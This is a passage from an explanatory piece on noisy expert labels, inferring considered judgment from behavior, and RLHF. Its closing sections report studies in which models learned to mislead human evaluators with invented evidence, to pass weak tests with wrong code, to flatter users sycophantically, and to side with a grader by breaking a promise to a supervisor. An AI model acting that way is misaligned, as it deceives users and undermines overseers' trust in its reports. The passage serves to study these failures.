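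For a new image, the network predicts all 31 doctors' opinions and averages them. This gives some of the benefit that Goldberg got by averaging 29 psychologists' judgments, without asking every doctor about every patient. In a second stage, the researchers gave each doctor's output a weight. They chose the weights so that, for each image, the weighted average of the predicted opinions of doctors who hadn't graded it best matched the actual opinions of those who had.

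The test set was 3,547 images that three retina specialists had adjudicated. A standard network trained on the doctors' average opinion chose the wrong grade 23.8% of the time. Modeling the doctors separately reduced this to 21.9%, and weighting them reduced it to 20.6%, or about 115 fewer errors. Cleaning the labels beforehand with a relative of the Dawid–Skene method barely helped (23.7%). Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help, perhaps because the doctors were too similar in skill and circumstances.

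### Using past decisions where experts agree

All these methods benefit from having several opinions on at least some cases, but archives of loan or welfare decisions usually have only one decision per case. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling gaps in outcome data with experts' decisions where the experts were consistent. Their later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), estimates experts' consistency when only one expert has assessed each case.

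One way to estimate whether experts are consistent is to train a model to predict their decisions, then estimate how its prediction for a case would change if a particular expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Statisticians call this the influence of those decisions. If many experts' decisions support a confident prediction, the experts are probably consistent about that kind of case. They probably aren't if the prediction depends mostly on one expert, or if different experts' decisions push it in opposite directions.

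The next step is to build a mixed set of labels, using the experts' decisions where they seem consistent and the observed outcomes elsewhere. This can help when the recorded outcome captures only part of what the experts care about. Suppose a child welfare agency records whether a child was later removed from home. Staff may also worry about neglected children who will stay at home, and a model trained only on removals would rate those children as low-risk. If staff consistently investigate reports about these children, the mixed labels will reflect that concern.

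The published version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency* reports tests of the method on simulated clinical decisions and on real child welfare data. It concludes that mixed labels led to better predictions than either outcomes or expert decisions alone. The simulations are the cleaner test because the researchers knew the right answers, whereas no agency has a complete record of which children were at risk.

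### When all the experts are wrong

Mixed labels can do harm if the experts are consistent only because they share a bias. The experts' decisions then replace outcomes that might have contradicted them.

Adjudication can similarly miss errors that all the experts share. The retina specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so if all three had missed the same lesion, nobody would have looked again. In the hidden-nodule example, three independent experts all miss the nodule 22% of the time, and they would do so more often if they tended to make the same errors.

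Experts can also make the same error because they all rely on the same limited evidence. Krause and colleagues had doctors identify diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina, by looking for fatty deposits in the photographs. Proper diagnosis generally requires a three-dimensional view or a cross-sectional scan. More discussion of the same photographs cannot supply the missing information, but scanning a sample of the patients would show how often the panel was wrong.

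Like Hui and Walter's method, the Dawid–Skene method assumes that labelers err independently once the true answer is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls "a simplified version of reality". Suppose Ben and Cleo trained together and now make exactly the same mistakes, still on 30% of the X-rays. Ana then disagrees with both of them on 340 of the 1,000. The majority vote makes Ben and Cleo look perfect and gives Ana an error rate of 34%, and further rounds do not change these estimates. The final labels are only 70% accurate, although the method assigns each one a probability of 100%. A developer who relied on these estimates might dismiss Ana, who is the best reader of the three.

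### What extra readings cost

Specialists' time limits how many labels a developer can improve. Krause and colleagues would have needed about 5 million readings, before any discussion, for three specialists to grade all 1.67 million training images. Their 3,737 consensus grades needed about 11,000 readings.

Single readings of many cases can be a better use of that time if the errors are random. Guan and colleagues suggest measuring the value of a label by the information it carries about the truth. For a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally common, a label with a random error rate of *e* is worth

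*I* = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

correct labels. In a test with handwritten digits, they estimated that 60,000 labels, 80% of them wrong at random, would be worth about 1,150 correct ones. They actually needed about 1,000 correct labels to get similar results.

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 readings by readers who are wrong at random 20% of the time. By this formula, 3,000 images with one reading each are worth 834 correct labels. If three people read each of 1,000 images, the majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the 1,000 labels are worth only 518. This favors single readings for training if the developer has enough images. The advantage does not hold for systematic errors, which more single readings reinforce, or for a test set, where each wrong label distorts the score.

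| Source of labels | Opinions needed | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | One per case | The whole archive |
| Majority vote | Usually three or more per case | Test sets and moderate training sets |
| Adjudication | Several per case, plus discussion | Test sets and small sets for tuning |
| Dawid–Skene | Several per case, with a record of who gave each | Cases that several people have already labeled |
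| Separate model of each doctor | At least one per case, and many cases per doctor | Large training sets |
| Expert consistency | One per case, with a record of who decided | Archives that also contain some outcomes |

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Voting and adjudication both keep one answer per case and discard the rest. That makes sense if the differences are slips, but less so if they reflect different standards. The doctors whose grades Guan and colleagues used disagreed with each other on 44.6% of images. When the same doctor graded an image again later, the grade changed 29.3% of the time. Individual doctors' inconsistency could therefore account for about two-thirds of the disagreement between them. The remaining third suggests lasting differences in skill or standards.

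*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, distinguishes three ways to train on conflicting labels: using the majority label, the distribution of labels, or each labeler's answers separately. If two of three radiologists call an X-ray clear, the majority label is "clear", while the distribution records a one-third vote for disease. In the case of the hidden nodules, a program needs that minority vote to find the disease.

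*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compared the first two approaches on enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Labelers disagreed most about the implicit enthymemes, and majority voting tended to label them as non-enthymemes. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit enthymemes, while one trained on the label distributions found 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

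Keeping every answer preserves careless mistakes along with real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to separate the two by adding information about labelers' backgrounds to a statistical model. If people from one background consistently answer differently from others, the model keeps both answers, but it discounts individuals who seem unreliable. When groups disagreed systematically in artificial data, it recovered the known answers better than traditional methods did. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups labelers by how often they agree, so it does not require information about their backgrounds. Neither method can distinguish a group with another legitimate standard from one with a shared misconception.

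Most work on modeling labelers individually concerns language, where people may reasonably differ about whether a comment is sexist. How far the approach should extend to medicine depends partly on whether an expert question has one true judgment. It seems most useful there for tasks with several accepted methods, such as outlining a brain tumor. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes PADL, a system that trains a separate image-outlining model on each medical professional's annotations. Another technique, jury learning, models each labeler and lets the user choose whose predicted opinions to combine. A hospital could use it to combine the predicted opinions of its chest specialists instead of those of everyone who labeled the images.

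## Inferring considered judgment from recorded behavior

Panels and repeated readings produce better labels, but most archives hold only one reading per case, often by a busy radiologist. Inversion would infer the expert's considered judgment from these records. In 2023 Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique that combined psychology and machine learning to do this.

### Why the labels are not enough

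In the earlier example, a hospital X-rays most of its car-crash victims at night, when tired radiologists rate every image too low. Suppose its archive shows an average rating of 50 for crash victims and 56 for other patients with similar images. At least two explanations fit these figures.

| Explanation | Crash victims | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists make no systematic error | 50 − 0 = 50 | 56 − 0 = 56 |
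| Fatigue lowers their ratings | 58 − 8 = 50 | 58 − 2 = 56 |

The first number in each sum is the average considered judgment, and the second is the systematic error. If there is no systematic error, the developer should leave the labels unchanged. If fatigue caused the error, the developer should add 8 points to the crash victims' ratings and 2 points to the others'. More ratings can't show which explanation is correct. Any other set of judgments would also fit the ratings if the developer treated the difference as error.

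In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their actions so that a machine can pursue the same goals. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *π*, which is what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

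The theorem states that for any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* produces *π* from *R*. This is true because a planner can produce *π* whatever the reward function is. A radiologist who usually reports fractures correctly might be trying to find them and succeeding, trying to miss them and failing, or following a habit with no aim. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer would not help. The same reasoning applies to a considered judgment, although it is not a reward function, if the judgment takes the place of *R* and the source of the errors takes the place of *p*.

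A wrong guess about the person's reward function can lead to a large loss. For any policy a machine adopts, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't infer a person's goals by choosing the simplest explanation that fits their behavior, as scientists often do with theories. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. "This person has no goals and always acts this way" takes little more code than the behavior itself, and so does "this person's goal is to do exactly what they do". A sensible account would be longer, they argue, because it has to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers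 seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This argument may prove too much. A physicist could also explain the history of the universe with a law stating that this history happens, yet physicists find better laws. Armstrong and Mindermann also did not prove that the sensible account is longer. It might be the shortest program that produces the behavior. But reversing both the goals and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity is not enough to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, adds that physicists can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict the same behavior, but a machine trying to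 help that person would act differently depending on which it used.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For radiologists, it seems safe to assume that they are trying to identify disease and do it better when rested. These assumptions rule out the radiologist who is trying to miss fractures, but they don't determine whether fatigue lowered the crash victims' ratings by 8 points or by none.

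A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip at random. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to

exp(*V*(*a*)),

where *V*(*a*) is the option's value to the person. If someone chooses one of two options 60% of the time, its value must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

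Methods that treat people as rational apart from random variation can work well on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer drivers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. But these methods give wrong results when people make systematic errors. In the 1,000-case example, the expert records "healthy" for 60% of patients with a nodule behind the heart. Such a method would infer that the expert considers "healthy" the better answer for these patients.

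Other researchers include particular biases in the planner. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Such a method might distinguish a pantry owner who wants more Doritos from one who can't resist them, if the data include behavior that differs between the two, such as buying only small bags. If the researchers include the wrong biases, the method can infer the wrong preferences with high confidence.

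Experts' private information makes inference even harder. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) notes that, without further constraints, private information can make any set of choices look rational. *Revealed Information* (2024) develops a method for finding which combinations of aims and prior beliefs could explain a judge's bail decisions.

This can rule out some explanations. Suppose a judge expects 10% of defendants to offend if released, and detains only those whose risk the judge puts at 50% or more after a hearing. If the judge reasons consistently, the risk estimates after the hearings must still average 10%. The detained share *d* contributes at least 0.5*d* to that average, so *d* can't exceed 20%. If the judge detains 40%, private information alone can't explain the record. The judge must expect more than 10% to offend, detain some defendants whose estimated risk is below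 50%, or reason inconsistently.

### How search engines correct for position

Web search is a working example of limited inversion. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when a better one is further down, because they often stop looking once they find something good enough. Researchers measured this position bias with eye-tracking studies and used the results to improve search rankings. Kleinberg and colleagues cite this as evidence that an inversion can be useful even if it recovers only part of a person's mental state.

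A simple version of the correction treats the click rate as the chance that someone looks at a result multiplied by the chance that they click on it after looking. Suppose people look at the first result 90% of the time and click on it 18% of the time, and look at the fifth result 30% of the time and click on it 12% of the time. Dividing clicks by looks gives 20% for the first result and 40% for the fifth, so the fifth is more appealing even though it gets fewer clicks.

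Eye tracking provides the figure needed to correct the behavioral data, but the correction doesn't show whether people were glad they read the page.

### Comparing quick choices with careful ones

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing behaviors that involve different amounts of thought. A click may be almost automatic, while a comment takes more deliberation. If clicks and comments suggest different preferences about some kind of post, the clicks are a poor guide to what users want. A hospital could similarly compare preliminary overnight reports with the final reports.

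*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that quick behavior misleads algorithms. In a laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four movies from 42 recommendations. The researchers gave each recommender a random name that suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes to choose, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the unhurried participants. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

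A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Neither the hurried nor the unhurried participants significantly favored their own group, but the algorithms trained on their choices did favor that group, by 3.3 and 1.9 places. Agan and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which removes much of the random variation and lets a small bias determine the ranking. The algorithms may also have learned chance patterns in those choices.

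The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, learns from quick reactions. People You May Know, which suggests new friends, learns from decisions that users described in a survey as more deliberate. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom while assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each feed and each poster's apparent race. The users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post.

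Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than others (standard error 0.21). The researchers also recorded friend suggestions for 436 of the users. They detected no bias in these and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. In an audit of 200 users in India that compared Hindus and Muslims, News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher (standard error 0.40). The difference for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but this sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to 0.84 places.

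For some of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each user had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten they had responded to. Users can respond only to posts they see, so the last figure probably reflects the feed's bias as well as their own.

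The audits are consistent with the theory that quick behavior makes algorithms more biased, but they don't isolate that cause. The two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways, and the researchers could not inspect either one. They also measured preferences differently for each, asking users how much they wanted to see a post but how familiar they were with a suggested friend. Some users may have exaggerated their interest in posts by people of other races, but the researchers did not tell users that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked had guessed.

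### Turning the gap into a correction

Agan and colleagues suggest using the gap between quick and careful behavior to estimate what people would choose on reflection, though they did not test this. X-ray ratings provide a simplified example. Suppose a kind of X-ray has an average rating of *Q* in quick preliminary readings and *C* in more careful final ones. Quick readings are too low by *k* times as many points as careful ones. The average considered judgment is then

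*J* = *C* + (*C* − *Q*)/(*k* − 1).

If *Q* is 50 and *C* is 54, the judgment is 58 when *k* is 2 and 56 when *k* is 3. *k* can't be calculated from the ratings, so it has to come from a psychological model or a separate measurement. Kleinberg and colleagues note that psychologists usually predict the direction of an effect (for example, that hurried people rely more on stereotypes) but seldom its size. The method also fails if quick and careful readings contain the same error.

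The same numbers show why balancing several objectives is not inversion. A weighted average of the two X-ray ratings lies between 50 and 54, so it cannot reach 58. TikTok's ranking formula was also a weighted average, combining predicted likes, comments and viewing time, according to a New York Times report that Agan and colleagues cite.

Another proposal is to measure considered judgments directly for a small sample. A social media company could ask some users what they want to see, learn which kinds of post get more clicks than their answers suggest, and adjust everyone's rankings. The company would not have to specify in advance which groups the algorithm might treat unfairly, because it could use the survey to find where clicks and answers differ. But the sample has to cover the relevant kinds of people and content. For example, if 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos and 18-year-old athletes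 mostly don't, a survey of athletes would give the wrong correction for older people.

Sometimes the best available answer is a range. If a developer knows only that *k* is between 2 and 3, the considered judgment in the example is between 56 and 58. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives similar ranges for AI systems. In one example, a medical AI has learned to choose between two treatments, and an observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a blood-pressure drug. The AI's past behavior is compatible with either choice, but it narrows the AI's preference for one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation assumes that the AI is competent and chooses what is best according to its own model of the world, which is a poor assumption for a tired radiologist.

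### A procedure for radiology

A hospital could combine these ideas to correct an archive of X-ray readings in four steps.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Record how long the radiologist had been working, the order of the cases and the time spent on each | These records capture the conditions that cause systematic errors |
| Have radiologists re-read a random sample when rested, with enough time and the patient's notes, but without seeing the first answer | The new readings are close to considered judgments |
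| Estimate how the difference between the readings depends on the working conditions and the kind of case | The sample includes enough cases of each kind |
| Apply the correction to the rest of the archive | Errors in the other cases follow the same pattern |

Suppose the archive has 100,000 rated X-rays. The hospital divides them into four groups, by whether the patient was in a crash and whether the radiologist was tired, and has 400 from each group re-read. If the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference in each group has a standard error of 1 point (20/√400), so a 10-point error from fatigue would be easy to detect. Adding 10 points to every rating by a tired radiologist would raise the crash victims' average from 50 to 58 and the other patients' from 56 to 58.

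The 1,600 new readings are probably too few to train the program from scratch, but they are enough to estimate four averages. The developer can then train the program on all 100,000 corrected ratings, which should average out the remaining random errors.

With yes-or-no labels, the developer would correct the reporting rate for each kind of case instead of individual answers. In the 1,000-case example, the expert reports 40% of the nodules behind the heart. If re-reading shows that the expert missed 60% of the nodules they would report on reflection, the corrected rate is 0.40/(1 − 0.60), or 100%. A classifier trained on that rate would report all of them. But if the expert still misses half of these nodules when rested, the correction raises the rate only to 50%.

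Re-reading is the hardest step to get right. Radiologists who know they are in a study may look harder than usual or report more doubtful findings, and they may remember some of the images. A different reader might have different standards, so the original radiologist should do the re-reading where possible. But that radiologist may have first read the image with information that is no longer available, such as a colleague's comment about the patient, and a correct first reading could then look like a mistake. The sample must also be random, or random within each group, because re-reading only disputed cases would exaggerate the error rate.

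The developer can test the correction by setting aside some of the re-read cases and checking whether the correction brings their original labels closer to the new readings. This test would not detect an error that the radiologists also make when rested.

No published system appears to have combined all four steps for radiologists by December 2026, but researchers have worked on similar problems. In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) aimed to remove the influence of earlier items on people's ratings. People can't use a rating scale in an absolute way and instead compare each item with recent ones.

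*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) studies evaluators who score candidates one at a time and can't revise earlier scores. Its algorithm corrects for the order in which candidates were scored and estimates how they should rank. In simulations and in data from online workers, it often beat a ranking based on the original scores. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better if evaluators score the way its model assumes, but the proof doesn't show that radiologists score that way.

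Even without information about working hours, the order of the labels can help show when labelers were paying less attention. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined how three people labeled texts for sentiment. As the work went on, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Runs of five or more became most common in the batches where the labelers' agreement fell most steeply. This suggests that their attention was slipping, although runs can also occur when similar texts arrive together.

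*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that uses information about labelers' fatigue, mood and past accuracy to choose who should label the next case. The system does not correct existing labels.

### Whether there is one judgment to recover

Inferring an expert's considered judgment from recorded behavior assumes that the expert has one. Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure "true preferences" or even define them precisely, and similar doubts apply to expert judgments.

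Experts can disagree after careful thought, as specialists do when they outline a brain tumor by different accepted methods. Inversion doesn't require agreement because it can estimate what each specialist would conclude on reflection, which removes slips but keeps real disagreements. A hospital would still have to decide whose judgment to follow.

A more fundamental objection is that people may form judgments only when someone asks for them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values. They also cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risky bets, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a radiologist's opinion of a faint shadow likewise depends on how someone asks, re-reading the image creates a new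 judgment instead of recovering an old one.

The hospital can test how serious this problem is by having rested radiologists read some images twice, weeks apart. Suppose the two rested readings differ on 4% of images, while the archived reading differs from either one on 20%. The radiologists' judgments are then fairly stable, and the archive often departs from them. If the rested readings differ from each other as often as they differ from the archive, re-reading doesn't give the model a more stable answer to predict. A developer could label the unstable cases with a range or a probability.

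Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that all reference standards depend on choices that people could have made differently. For example, a widely used mushroom dataset has only two labels, "edible" and "poisonous". Its creators labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous" and did not preserve which ones, so correcting the labels for human error cannot recover the experts' doubt.

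A re-reading depends on choices such as how much time to allow and which notes to provide, just as the labels in the archive depend on the hospital's shift schedule and software. This is a good reason to document the conditions of a re-reading, but it doesn't imply that readings are equally useful whether the reader is tired or rested.

In law, a decision can itself settle the question. Once a judge sentences someone to two years in prison, that is the sentence unless a court changes it, even if the judge might have decided differently on another day. But the ruling settles only that case, and if it reflected the judge's impatience, it is a poor guide to future cases.

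Some legal decisions also depend on a prediction that can be wrong. *Man and machine* (2026) discusses a study of bail decisions in which the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. A judge's decision is binding even if the judge gets that risk wrong. Other decisions about whether to jail or release someone often depend on more than the risk of another crime, so a judge who departs from a risk estimate isn't necessarily mistaken.

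*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines whether simple rules can capture judges' bail decisions, whether those rules stay consistent over time, and when no reasonable rule explains what a judge did. A consistent rule is evidence of a stable way of judging, although a stable prejudice would also produce one. Decisions that fit no rule could be arbitrary or could reflect information that only the judge had.

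### Who decides which judgment counts

Whoever sets the conditions for re-reading decides whether the expert's quick or careful judgment counts. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting. For example, an experienced radiologist may recognize a tumor at a glance and then wrongly dismiss it after more thought. If biopsies or later scans are available for some patients, the hospital can use them to check whether quick or careful readings are more accurate.

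The choice also depends on what the system is for. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a blog post that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, argues that people attribute preferences to others in order to satisfy them, not to predict behavior. A system that reads X-rays is meant to help patients, who need the expert's judgment only as a guide to what is wrong with them. If quick readings find more cancers without causing too many false alarms, patients are better off with a system that learns from them.

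Essay marking and admissions often lack such a test, so choosing the conditions partly means choosing the standards. A school could ask its assessors to agree in advance on how much time and information they need to judge an application fairly. That would stop the developer from choosing the conditions that gave the most convenient results. But some assessors at St George's would probably have defended their prejudice after any amount of reflection, so applicants or a regulator would also need a say.

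## Language models trained on human ratings

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use ratings because no later event shows whether a chatbot gave good advice about, for example, a difficult email. RLHF raises the inversion problem because each rating records the rater's decision, which may differ from what they would judge after more careful thought. For example, a hurried rater may prefer a confident answer that they would reject after checking it.

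### From ratings to behavior

RLHF begins with a language model that can already write answers. It usually has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

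The reward model is a model of the raters, much as Goldberg's formulas were models of psychologists. Like many methods of inverse reinforcement learning, it usually assumes that people are noisily rational. If raters choose one answer over another 60% of the time, the first answer's score ends up about 0.4 higher than the second's.

In the third step, developers limit how far the language model can move from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the ideal result of this training, in which the probability of each answer *y* is proportional to

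*π*₀(*y*) × exp(*βr*(*y*)).

Here *π*₀(*y*) is the answer's probability before training, *r*(*y*) is its score, and *β* is the strength of the training.

Suppose a language model agrees with a user's stated false belief 20% of the time before training. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems friendlier. Each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time when *β* is 5 and 94% of the time when *β* is 10. The classifier amplified the expert's tendency to miss hidden nodules in a similar way.

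RLHF can also make a reward model's rare errors common. An X-ray classifier that misreads 1% of X-rays makes about one mistake per 100 patients, because it has no influence over which patients come to the hospital. But a reward model scores answers that the language model produces, and training moves the language model toward any answers that score too high.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of the answers a language model might write are wrong but score higher than every correct answer. A single answer has a 1% chance of being one of these, but the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A flaw that hardly affects the reward model's measured accuracy can therefore determine most of the answers users see.

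### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training produces answers that fool both people and the reward model. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had no time limit, so it was closer to considered judgment than a quick rating is.

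The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of arguments in this task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In a second task, the language model wrote computer programs. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated their evaluators' habits by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests.

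People then judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
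| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose after training. The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and its invented evidence became more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

More careful ratings did not prevent this. The first reward model was trained on evaluations from people without a time limit, yet evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers from the language model trained with it, which is worse than chance. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. They used models that are small by current standards and did not test whether evaluators with more time would have noticed the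 errors.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them inappropriately. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Some experts had raised concerns before the release, but OpenAI relied on positive test results, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

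Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their behavior.

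It is less clear how much of language models' sycophancy comes from human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether they are already sycophantic before RLHF.

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

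Human raters preferred more agreeable answers only slightly more often than less agreeable ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

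But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters still favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored disagreement. The choice of raters and instructions may therefore matter a great deal. Even a small average preference is a concern, because strong training can amplify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, so they did not measure how much amplification occurs.

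Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. A rater may choose the more supportive answer despite knowing that it is wrong, or may share the false belief. A rater who shares the belief might not change the rating even with more time to reflect. Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, but have not tested this.

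They also propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with false beliefs. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.4 would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the penalty would not remove sycophancy that the model already had.

Some sycophancy also depends on what a model is told about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching description of the user before each question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

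### Siding with the grader

A language model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both strategies produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes a similar ambiguity in human behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The study used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The study's grader is an automated program that scores code, not a human rater.

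The researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. If each copy writes in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The researchers trained other copies on documents about conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

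Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The balance between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little.

The researchers then tested a conflict over honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

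| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. If the pattern is general, better ratings would only partly solve the problem. A model that follows the grader behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior, so training does not push it to stop following the grader.

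### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Raters may also lack the skill to judge a very capable model, however much time they have. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this using a weak language model in place of the human. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels.

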